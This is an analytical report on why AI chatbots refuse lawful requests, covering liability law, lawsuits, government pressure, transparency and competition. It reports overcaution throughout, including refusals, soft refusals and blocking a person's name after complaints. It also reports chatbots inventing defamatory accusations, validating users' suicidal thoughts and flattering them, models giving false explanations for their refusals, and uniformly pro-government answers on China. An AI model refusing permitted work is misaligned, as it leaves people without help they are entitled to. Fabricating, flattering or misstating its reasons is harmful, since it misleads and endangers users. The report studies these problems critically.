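With these figures, the firm will refuse any question with a risk above 1 in 2.5 billion. An answer worth $1 to the user does more good than harm until the risk reaches about 1 in 5 million. The firm therefore refuses questions it ought to answer when the risk is between those two levels.

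The firm may refuse even if it expects to win every lawsuit. If each case costs $200,000 to defend, the expected cost of answering is $0.02, still ten times the gain. Wu similarly notes that the expense of defeating meritless claims gives companies a reason to block lawful material.

The example leaves out the customers a firm loses by refusing. If one refusal in 400 makes a subscriber worth $240 cancel, each refusal costs the firm $0.60 on average, and it will answer after all. Some supporters of liability rely on this market discipline to prevent excessive blocking. Wu doubts that it is enough, because users often have little choice and may not know what they are missing.

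The firm can also alter the answer instead of withholding it, for example by leaving out the doses and telling the user to ask a pharmacist. If refusing lost it no customers, the firm would have to cut the risk by more than 99.6 per cent for answering to be more profitable than refusing. An answer that cautious may be of little use, so the incentive to refuse can also produce soft refusals.

### Section 230 and text a model writes

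Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, spares American websites most of this problem. It forbids courts to treat a website as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". If someone defames a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the author but not Facebook. According to Wu, courts apply this protection even when the site has refused the victim's request to remove the post.

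Section 230 protects online services from liability for information provided by "another" content provider. When ChatGPT invents a crime and attributes it to a real person, nobody else supplied the accusation, even though other people wrote the training data and the user wrote the prompt. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion featuring Eugene Volokh, concludes that Section 230 offers no protection for AI-generated content. Social media companies are in a better position because they can attribute content to third parties. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* describes Meta's argument that a young woman was addicted to third parties' content and not to its platforms. OpenAI could hardly make the same argument about conversations with ChatGPT, because ChatGPT generates the replies.

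A developer might still have a defence when its model only repeats what somebody else wrote, such as a passage from a news article. If courts accepted that defence, quoting would carry less legal risk for developers than summarising, even when a summary would serve the reader better.

Section 230 has also become less useful to the companies it does cover. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that the law is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt's *section 230* coverage that the law's main value was ending bad cases as early as possible. In the example above, a company that wins late may still pay the $200,000.

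In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed excluding claims about generative AI from Section 230, but their bill did not pass. AI Law Wiki's *AI & Law News for April 25, 2026* (2026) describes two companion California bills on child safety in chatbots, SB 1119 and AB 2023. Bills of that kind would add duties for developers rather than remove a defence.

### Defamation

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, radio host Mark Walters sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused him of embezzlement. In May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026) explains that the court relied partly on OpenAI's proof that it had warned users about errors. Walters argued that OpenAI was at fault because it marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could make things up,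 but he had no evidence that anyone at the company could have known that this answer would probably be false.

*Walters* encourages developers to warn users, which is much less restrictive than refusing. If a clear disclaimer usually protects the company, its model can keep answering questions about real people.

The conservative activist Robby Starbuck has brought a stronger claim against Google, because he says he told the company about the problem. According to his complaint, he learned in December 2023 that Google's chatbot Bard was linking him to a white supremacist, and he complained publicly on X. An employee tried to help but failed. Starbuck wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025. His lawsuit lists 22 later statements, including that he had raped a minor and shot a man in the leg. Google does not claim that any of them is true.

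PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* reports that Starbuck wants $15 million and that Google said most of the issues involved Bard's hallucinations, which it had dealt with in 2023. In court, Google argued that he had not identified who received the statements, had shown no damages and had not shown "actual malice". Public figures must prove actual malice, which means that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Google did not base its motion to dismiss on Section 230.

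On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case. This was a limited victory for Starbuck, because at that stage Delaware law requires only that a claim be possible, not probable. She even accepted, for the time being, his allegation that Google's AI had admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people like him, because she would not disregard it before the parties had exchanged evidence. A model's account of its own workings is poor evidence, as the Oversight Board found when it asked models why they refused.

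More important for refusals, she held that Starbuck's letters might help prove that Google knew its AI was producing falsehoods and did nothing. If later courts agree, each complaint will make it legally riskier to answer questions about the person who complained, and the cheapest response for a company may be to stop its model from discussing that person at all. Users would then see refusals like ChatGPT's refusal to discuss Jonathan Zittrain, which the Brennan Center cites as an example of crude filtering.

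Wu warned that if a website becomes liable for a comment once someone complains, anyone can get an unflattering comment removed by complaining, even when it is true. A politician could get a chatbot's accurate summary of a scandal blocked in the same way. However, it would be hard to justify making Starbuck put up with invented rape accusations so that others can read about real scandals. A developer could serve both interests by correcting the false claims or making the model cite sources for any accusation, but that takes more work than blocking a name.

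Starbuck had sued Meta earlier, after its chatbot generated the false claim that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that he later dropped the case. He and Meta settled in August 2025, and he then advised the company on AI bias. A political activist gained a say in how a developer thinks about bias through a private lawsuit, but that doesn't show that Meta changed any answers.

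### Suicide, delusions and medical advice

The largest group of lawsuits concerns users who were harmed after long or intimate conversations with a chatbot, as in *Garcia*. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old boy allege that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, they claim that the chatbot validated his suicidal thoughts and gave him explicit information about methods. They argue that OpenAI was negligent and that ChatGPT was a defective product. The defect claim depends on what an ordinary customer would expect of a safe product, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). OpenAI denies causing the death and has argued that the boy broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT told him more than 100 times to seek help.

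The National Law Review reports that a San Francisco court coordinated twelve such cases against OpenAI in February 2026. By 1 December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* describes families waiting to learn whether the law can hold the company responsible.

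These suits would not all encourage the same refusals. Few people object if a model declines to describe suicide methods to a distressed teenager, although a nurse or a novelist may occasionally lose something useful. Medical questions are harder. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a man says bad advice made him delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to reduce the medicine keeping her alive.

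A developer could avoid both claims by refusing to discuss treatment, but this would also turn away patients who want to understand a prescription, including some who can't easily see a doctor. If one of them were harmed for lack of information, probably nobody would sue the developer, and a court would have no obvious basis for finding it liable.

It is even less clear what a developer should restrict after a case like that of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing", from ancient Greek ethics, came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. He believes these conversations convinced Mathias that someone of his character was bound to suffer. Banning particular facts would not have prevented this, and it would be absurd to ban discussing Aristotle with teenagers.

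The families mostly blame how OpenAI designed ChatGPT, especially its tendency to agree with users. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) reports that courts have let claims proceed, as in *Garcia*, when they target the design and not individual messages. This should reduce the pressure to refuse, since a company can make its model less flattering without making it less informative. But the alleged design defects include a "lack of safeguards", and a safeguard is often a refusal. The distinction between design and messages protects lawful speech only if courts look closely at what the missing safeguard would have blocked.

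OpenAI answers differently when a user has hurt someone else. A woman sued it over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. If courts reject this defence, developers will have reason to treat many ordinary questions about guns or crowded places as possible preparation for an attack.

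### The eight states' suits

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they mainly accuse the company of deceiving the public by presenting a harmful product as safe. They allege that ChatGPT has encouraged delusions, assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, and given dangerous medical advice. They also complain of poor tax advice, damage to critical thinking, and the collection of children's data without proper consent. Florida had filed a similar suit in June.

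OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The company also says that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skill-building or productivity (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). But the lawsuits are about the few who talk to it for hours, whose use is hard to infer from an average.

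A deception claim penalizes a company for selling something that differs from what it promised. OpenAI could reduce that difference by promising less, without restricting anything. But the states also want courts to order changes in how ChatGPT operates, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). If a judge ordered such a change and it led ChatGPT to refuse a lawful request, a government would clearly have caused the refusal. But it would have acted in open court, where OpenAI could object and appeal. Bambauer objected to jawboning because it avoids those checks.

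Andrew Bailey relied on the same kind of consumer protection law in 2025, when he accused AI companies of suppressing favourable answers about Trump. Developers therefore have to consider attorneys general who think their models restrict too much as well as those who think they restrict too little. The pressure to restrict is stronger, because a child's death is a much stronger basis for a lawsuit than an unfavourable ranking of a president.

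### Did the lawsuits change the models?

Several companies restricted their chatbots after being sued, but the order of events alone doesn't show that the lawsuits were the reason.

In October 2025, a year after Garcia sued, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18, and it did so the following month. Other families had sued by then, but the company also cited news reports and questions from regulators. Garcia's lawsuit probably contributed to this restriction, but it can't explain an earlier one, the loss of the app's 12-and-over rating two months before she sued.

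OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. It also announced a system that would estimate users' ages and treat anyone it was unsure about as a minor. Adults whom the system mistakes for teenagers therefore also get the more restricted chatbot until they prove their age.

In August 2026, two months after Florida sued it, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger guardrails and parental controls. The same month, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state and promised stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. Levy reports that Meta quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar measures. OpenAI may have been reacting to Florida's lawsuit, to Meta's settlement or to parents who wanted such a product.

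Meta's appeal to its competitors makes sense given the arithmetic above. A company that restricts alone loses customers to less cautious ones, but if all of them restrict, customers have no less cautious company to switch to, so each company loses less business by refusing. OpenAI also said it wanted policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". Industry-wide rules are fairer to the company that behaves well, but they also remove the main commercial penalty for refusing too much.

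There is evidence that this penalty works. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health. He came close to admitting over-restriction when he acknowledged that this had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems, though he cited concern for users and not fear of lawsuits. He also promised to relax the restrictions, even though the Raines had sued two months earlier.

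Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues found that political refusals had also become less common by September 2025, so liability had evidently not made developers more cautious about everything. This is expected, because the lawsuits over deaths concerned vulnerable users, not Facebook posts about reparations.

Internal messages could show why a company changed its model, and the families' lawyers may obtain some if their cases go far enough. Researchers could also compare companies that families have sued with similar companies that haven't been sued. If refusals about self-harm rose only at the sued companies, soon after the suits, lawsuits would be a better explanation than public concern, which affects the whole industry.

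### Strict liability, negligence and safe harbours

How much a developer makes its model refuse depends partly on which rule the courts apply. Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. A safe harbour protects the manufacturer from liability, sometimes only if it meets certain conditions.

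In the earlier question about medicines, the firm earns $0.002 and the expected harm is $0.50. The simplifying assumptions here are that strict liability covers any harm the answer causes, and that a court judging negligence weighs the user's benefit against the risk.

| Rule | Firm's expected payment | Answer worth $1 | Answer worth $0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $0.50 | Refuses | Refuses |
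| Negligence, if courts never err | Nothing for the $1 answer, $0.50 for the other | Answers | Refuses |
| Negligence, if courts err one time in ten | $0.05 for the $1 answer, $0.45 for the other | Refuses | Refuses |
| Unconditional safe harbour | Nothing | Answers | Answers |

A negligence rule gives the right result in both cases only if courts apply it without error. If they err one time in ten, it fails, because the expected liability of $0.05 is still 25 times what the firm earns. Negligence therefore discourages useful answers less than strict liability does only if developers can predict what courts will consider reasonable. Developers can't predict this yet because the main cases are undecided.

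Real product law is less severe than the first row, because a plaintiff must still prove a defect. But George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) notes that most US states recognise strict liability for products, and that some consider the rules "highly punitive". How severe chatbot liability is therefore depends largely on whether courts treat a chatbot as a product.

Unconditional immunity removes the legal reason to refuse, but it also lets the firm give the $0.10 answer, which does more harm than good. A conditional safe harbour could avoid that if legislators chose the conditions well. American copyright law shows how they can choose badly. It protects websites that remove material after a complaint, and R Street's *Jawboning in Plain Sight* (2024) argues that the result is unconstitutional censorship. Wu cites a study in which more than 30 per cent of copyright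 takedown notices raised substantive legal questions. For chatbots, making immunity conditional on referring suicidal users to a helpline would probably suppress little lawful speech, but making it conditional on never discussing suicide would suppress a lot.

Supporters of liability can fairly reply that, without it, a firm has little financial reason to avoid answers that hurt people. Some of the scholars Wu discusses accept that liability suppresses some lawful speech but think preventing serious harm justifies that. Tushnet (2012) argues that the First Amendment leaves Congress broad freedom to choose among liability rules for online intermediaries. She also observes that these companies have power over speakers without a matching responsibility to them.

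The case for liability is stronger for chatbots than for websites. When Section 230 protects Facebook from a suit over a defamatory post, the victim can still try to sue the author. Google's accusations against Starbuck had no other author, so if Google were immune he would probably have nobody to sue. Developers also have more ways to prevent harm than a message board does. They can train a model to be more accurate, flatter less and notice when a user is in danger, and the prospect of paying damages gives them a reason to spend money on this.

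A company pays damages for harmful answers but doesn't receive the benefit of useful ones. It could recover some of that benefit by charging more for medical advice, much as doctors' fees help pay for their insurance. This would keep the answers available, though not to people who rely on a free chatbot because they can't afford a doctor.

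## Whether users can see a restriction and go elsewhere

A patient whose chatbot won't discuss a prescription can get an answer from another one, but only if the patient notices the refusal and the other chatbot behaves differently. The defence of refusals as editorial choices relies on both conditions. Newspaper readers know that a paper has an editor, and they can buy a different paper. If a model's users can't tell that someone has restricted an answer, or find the same restriction everywhere, the comparison with a newspaper is much less convincing.

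### What governments disclosed

In 2026, the Oversight Board tried to learn about official influence by sending governments freedom of information requests. Asare-Kyei explains that the Board chose the five countries partly from social media companies' reports on government requests, because it thought officials who often approach those companies might also approach AI developers. It wrote to six agencies in Brazil, four in India, four in the UK, and one each in Germany and South Africa. It asked about attempts to change models' answers, requests for users' prompts, and the legal basis for any request.

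None of the 16 agencies supplied the information. South Africa's communications department never formally responded. Britain's technology department said answering would exceed the legal cost limit, and did not reply after the Board narrowed its questions. India's Election Commission refused, and refused again when the Board appealed.

Most of the others said that they had no such information or no relevant policy. Two of these answers seem inconsistent with public events. India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology gave one, although in 2024 its junior minister had accused Gemini of breaking the law and the ministry had then issued an advisory on AI models. Ofcom gave the other, months after it contacted X about Grok's images. Both answers may have been honest. The minister complained in a post on X, and Ofcom dealt with X as a social network, so the agencies may not have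 thought that the Board's questions covered these events. But an agency can evidently press a company in public and still report that it has nothing to disclose, so such a reply is weak evidence that no pressure occurred.

### What companies publish

AI companies publish much more about government requests for users' data than about requests to change a model. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 requests for content in the first half of 2026, 620 for other user data and 28 emergency requests. It gives no figure for requests to change what ChatGPT writes.

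OpenAI's policy on removing content (OpenAI, 2026) requires officials to write from a government email address, explain the legal basis and identify the content unambiguously. The company then considers its own rules, the legal basis and the effect on users' human rights. But an official who wants ChatGPT to stop ranking presidents can't identify the content, because ChatGPT hasn't written it yet. OpenAI also promises, with some exceptions, to notify users before it hands over their data, but it only reserves the right to notify them of removal demands.

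OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* reports that the company received no orders from EU member states that year. It counts only legally binding orders, so it would not include a public appeal like the Dutch data protection authority's over voting advice.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) is mostly about users who break the rules. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans after 398,000 appeals. The company also publishes reports on government requests for data, and says it notifies affected users unless the law forbids it or there is an emergency. Its reporting has no category for requests to change Claude's answers.

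Musk's xAI, which now operates as SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), tells officials how to request information about users, but its guidelines don't mention requests to change Grok. X's *Information Requests* page describes separate figures on legal demands to withhold posts and accounts. Those figures would cover Turkey's order against dozens of Grok's posts, but not a private request to retrain Grok.

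Meta publishes some information on government requests to remove posts. Since 2024, on the Oversight Board's advice, it has also told users when it removed their post because of a government request. Telling users is easier with a post than with a model's answer, because Meta knows which post it removed and why.

Google's reporting on removals is the most useful precedent. *Government requests to remove content* lists 40,239 requests in the first half of 2024, covering 604,741 items. The figures include requests to check whether content breaks Google's own rules, so some came from officials who had no law to rely on. Google notes that governments often target political criticism, sometimes citing defamation, privacy or even copyright law.

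However, these figures also depend on someone being able to identify existing content. Maynard's *Government Requests to Remove Content from Google* defines an "item" as a specific web address, video, account or other piece of content. If an Indian official privately asked Google to stop Gemini from discussing Modi, the request would include no item. An AI company would have to record details such as the subject, the model and the change the official wanted instead.

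Companies can choose to disclose informal government requests. Bernama's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model After US Government Request* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in June that it was limiting its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners because the US government had asked it to. The request concerned who could use the models, not what they wrote. Customers were waiting for the models, so OpenAI could hardly have hidden the limited release, but it could change a model's answer about a politician without anyone noticing.

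### Why a model can't explain its refusal

A user who finds nothing in the public record may ask the model itself. In the Board's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to write a flyer against Turkey's President Erdoğan on the grounds that it couldn't create protest materials about world leaders. Its response included the line "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country." But it wrote the flyer every time the target was Donald Trump or King Charles, and in one of five attempts when the target was Erdoğan.

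Gemini 3 Pro cited a similar rule when it refused to criticise Xi Jinping, but it wrote every flyer requested against six other leaders. Eight of the ten models sometimes wrote that they could not target particular leaders, but at other times did. If the companies had such a rule, their models did not follow it consistently.

A model generates an explanation for a refusal the same way it generates any other text, by producing words that fit what came before. It may therefore cite a rule against attacking politicians even if the company has no such rule. The model cannot look up which rater, document or training example led it to refuse. Its explanation is sometimes right, because it may have learned some of its developer's published rules and can read its system prompt, but the user cannot tell when.

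A wrong explanation can mislead users about whether a government or the developer is responsible for a restriction. When Gemini mentions Thailand's law against insulting the king, a user may conclude that Thailand put pressure on Google, though the test contains no evidence of that. If a model cites company policy, the user may blame the developer for a restriction that an official demanded.

### How much models differ

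Someone who does notice a refusal can often get the text elsewhere. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash never refused when the Board asked for a protest flyer, so our user in Brisbane could switch to one of them and have the flyer within a minute.

The best chatbot depends on the task, because a model that will write any flyer may still decline to give a political opinion. Someone who wants both may need two chatbots, and has to try them to learn which one helps with each task.

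This variety weakens the argument that a few companies impose the same limits on everyone. Competition may also have contributed to the fall in refusals between The Future of Free Speech's 2024 and 2025 tests, though the figures don't show why.

Competition does less to limit soft refusals, because a customer who receives a bland flyer may assume that the model writes badly or that there is little to say against the king. Published comparisons of models would help, but they soon go out of date because developers replace their models every few months.

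### The open-weight alternative

A developer can change a closed model at any time, but not a copy of an open-weight model that someone has already downloaded. The person running the copy can also retrain it to refuse less. Open-weight models that are good enough to replace a closed model therefore limit how far its developer can restrict it before customers leave.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. For each open-weight model, he finds the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177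 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

These are gaps between public models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Other measures differ somewhat. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Developers may tune their models to public tests, so private tests are probably a better guide to performance on new tasks.

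A lag of this size hardly matters for political writing, since much older models could write a good flyer. It matters more for difficult medical or legal questions, where a weaker model may make more mistakes.

The difficulty of running a leading model is a bigger obstacle than the model's age. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled an earlier model, Kimi K3, because it had run out of computing capacity. Krywko (2026) explains in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that releasing the weights would let other organisations host and modify the model. Few individuals could host a model this large, so most people need a host, which may add its own filters.

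### Chinese restrictions in open models

The strongest open-weight model also comes from a country that requires developers to restrict political content, and downloading a model does not remove what its developer trained into it. The two DeepSeek models in the Board's test ran on Google's cloud, yet they said no every time they answered whether there were good reasons to protest against a Chinese authority. Across all the opinion questions about China, all 60 of DeepSeek-V3.2's replies were favourable to the authorities, as were 84 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's 56 replies, compared with 2 per cent of R1's answers about Turkey.

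Kimi may have similar limits, since the Kimi model that Liu and colleagues tested would plan a petition in Canada but not in China. A company with the necessary skills could try to remove such restrictions through training, but it would have to find them first, and flattering answers are harder to find than refusals.

A user could still combine models, using a Chinese one where Western models are too cautious and a Western one for questions about China. This works only for people who know each model's limits. Anyone who wants to avoid Chinese rules altogether can use Ergo, though it lags by another three months by Raschka's measure.

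### When someone else picks the model

Many people use AI through a product that somebody else chose. An employer may provide one approved chatbot and forbid the rest, and a bank's customers get whichever model the bank has licensed. These users cannot switch to another model without changing jobs or banks.

Governments are now also large users. *GovChat*, a study based on press releases and public records requests, catalogued chatbots at 53 US federal agencies, in all 50 states and in 77 local governments. It also collected 3,216 conversations between officials and chatbots from 15 state and local jurisdictions. If an official uses a chatbot to summarise residents' complaints about the police and the model tones them down, the official and the residents may not realise it. The residents did not choose the model and may not know that the official used one.

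Competition works differently when the buyer is not the person who meets the refusal. An employer may prefer a cautious model, since an offensive answer could embarrass the company while a needless refusal wastes a few minutes of an employee's time. The Board points out that a business can add its own rules to a foundation model but may find it much harder to remove those the developer built in. The new federal contract clause requires vendors to report some changes in a model's behaviour to the government, but not to the people using the model.

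### Would the Board's remedies work?

The Board wants companies to tell users when a law, a company policy, a government request or informal pressure has affected an answer. This would be easy for filters and system prompts, because the company knows which rule caused the restriction. A filter that applies Thai law could display a message naming that law.

Notices would be much harder to provide for refusals that come from training. The company often doesn't know the cause, and if it let the model write the notice, users would get more of the unreliable explanations the Board found. A soft refusal might not trigger a notice. Notices are also unlikely to reveal informal pressure, since a company that had given in to an official would have to announce it to the public, including the official. The Board asks for notices about informal pressure in its summary, but mentions only legal restrictions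 in the closing pages of its report.

Regular reports on government requests have a better chance of exposing such pressure if companies count every approach by an official, not just binding orders. Google counts requests made under its own rules, which shows that this is feasible. The clerical work would cost little compared with running a model. The political risk is greater, because an attorney general may open an investigation after a company reports his phone call. FIRE has proposed that federal officials disclose their contacts with companies. This would make the companies' reports more reliable, because each side's records could expose omissions in the other's. Neither kind of disclosure would detect a company that restricts its model out of fear before any official contacts it.

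The Board also asks companies to publish how they will respond to government demands that conflict with human rights law. Such a policy could make demands easier to resist, because a company could point to a rule it applies to every government, though the policy would not reveal any particular demand. The company might also promise to apply a restriction only in the country that requires it, as Google does when it removes some search results only in Australia. A company that keeps these promises could lose a market.

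The Board's remaining proposal is that developers check for human rights problems at every stage, from choosing training data to release. Basic checks seem affordable, since the Board's own experiment needed only about 1,400 requests per model. A company could run a similar test on each new version and publish the results, which would help users find a model that will make a flyer and help show when any sudden change happened.

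These checks would find a restriction whatever its cause, but they wouldn't reveal whether an official was responsible. The company would also still have to decide what to do about it. If a model refuses to write flyers because it associates them with danger to protesters, training it to comply might help someone in Brisbane but endanger someone in Bangkok. The company would also be testing its own model, so outside researchers should be able to repeat the tests.

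The Board recommends that developers describe their restrictions in standard documents for business and government customers, so that people who use a model inside someone else's product can learn about them. This should take little extra work, since many developers already publish such documents, but it helps employees and residents only if the customer passes the information on.

AEI's *Chilling Political Dissent* notes that the Oversight Board focuses on transparency, while the reasons for the refusals remain an unresolved "black-box issue". The Board's recommendations are also voluntary. Meta has to respond to its policy recommendations, but the Board has no formal way to influence other AI companies, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*.

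### What the public wants

Surveys suggest that people want limits on AI but distrust those who would set them. In The Future of Free Speech's 33-country survey, political deepfakes had the least support of any AI content, and no more than 38 per cent of respondents in any country approved of them. In every country except Taiwan, the most common view was that governments and technology companies should regulate AI together.

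Americans are divided over such limits. In a May 2025 poll by FIRE, about 47 per cent of respondents put free speech in politics first, even if that meant tolerating some deception, while 41 per cent put protection from misinformation first. In the same poll, 69 per cent were at least moderately concerned that the government might use AI rules to silence criticism of elected officials. FIRE campaigns for free speech, and its wording may have influenced the answers, but a Pew survey also found distrust, with nearly six in ten US adults expecting the government to regulate AI inadequately.

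These views are compatible, because someone can want a chatbot to refuse to make deepfakes of politicians and also fear that politicians will use the same rule to stop satire. That person has a good reason to want companies to publish officials' requests, though none of these survey questions covered that.

The surveys also suggest that competition has limits. If most customers like cautious chatbots, the largest companies will probably keep selling them, and people who want fewer restrictions will have to rely on smaller competitors or open-weight models. That is acceptable for someone who can choose a model and notices when it refuses, but it does little to help an employee who has only one approved chatbot and may need an answer that most customers would be content to do without.
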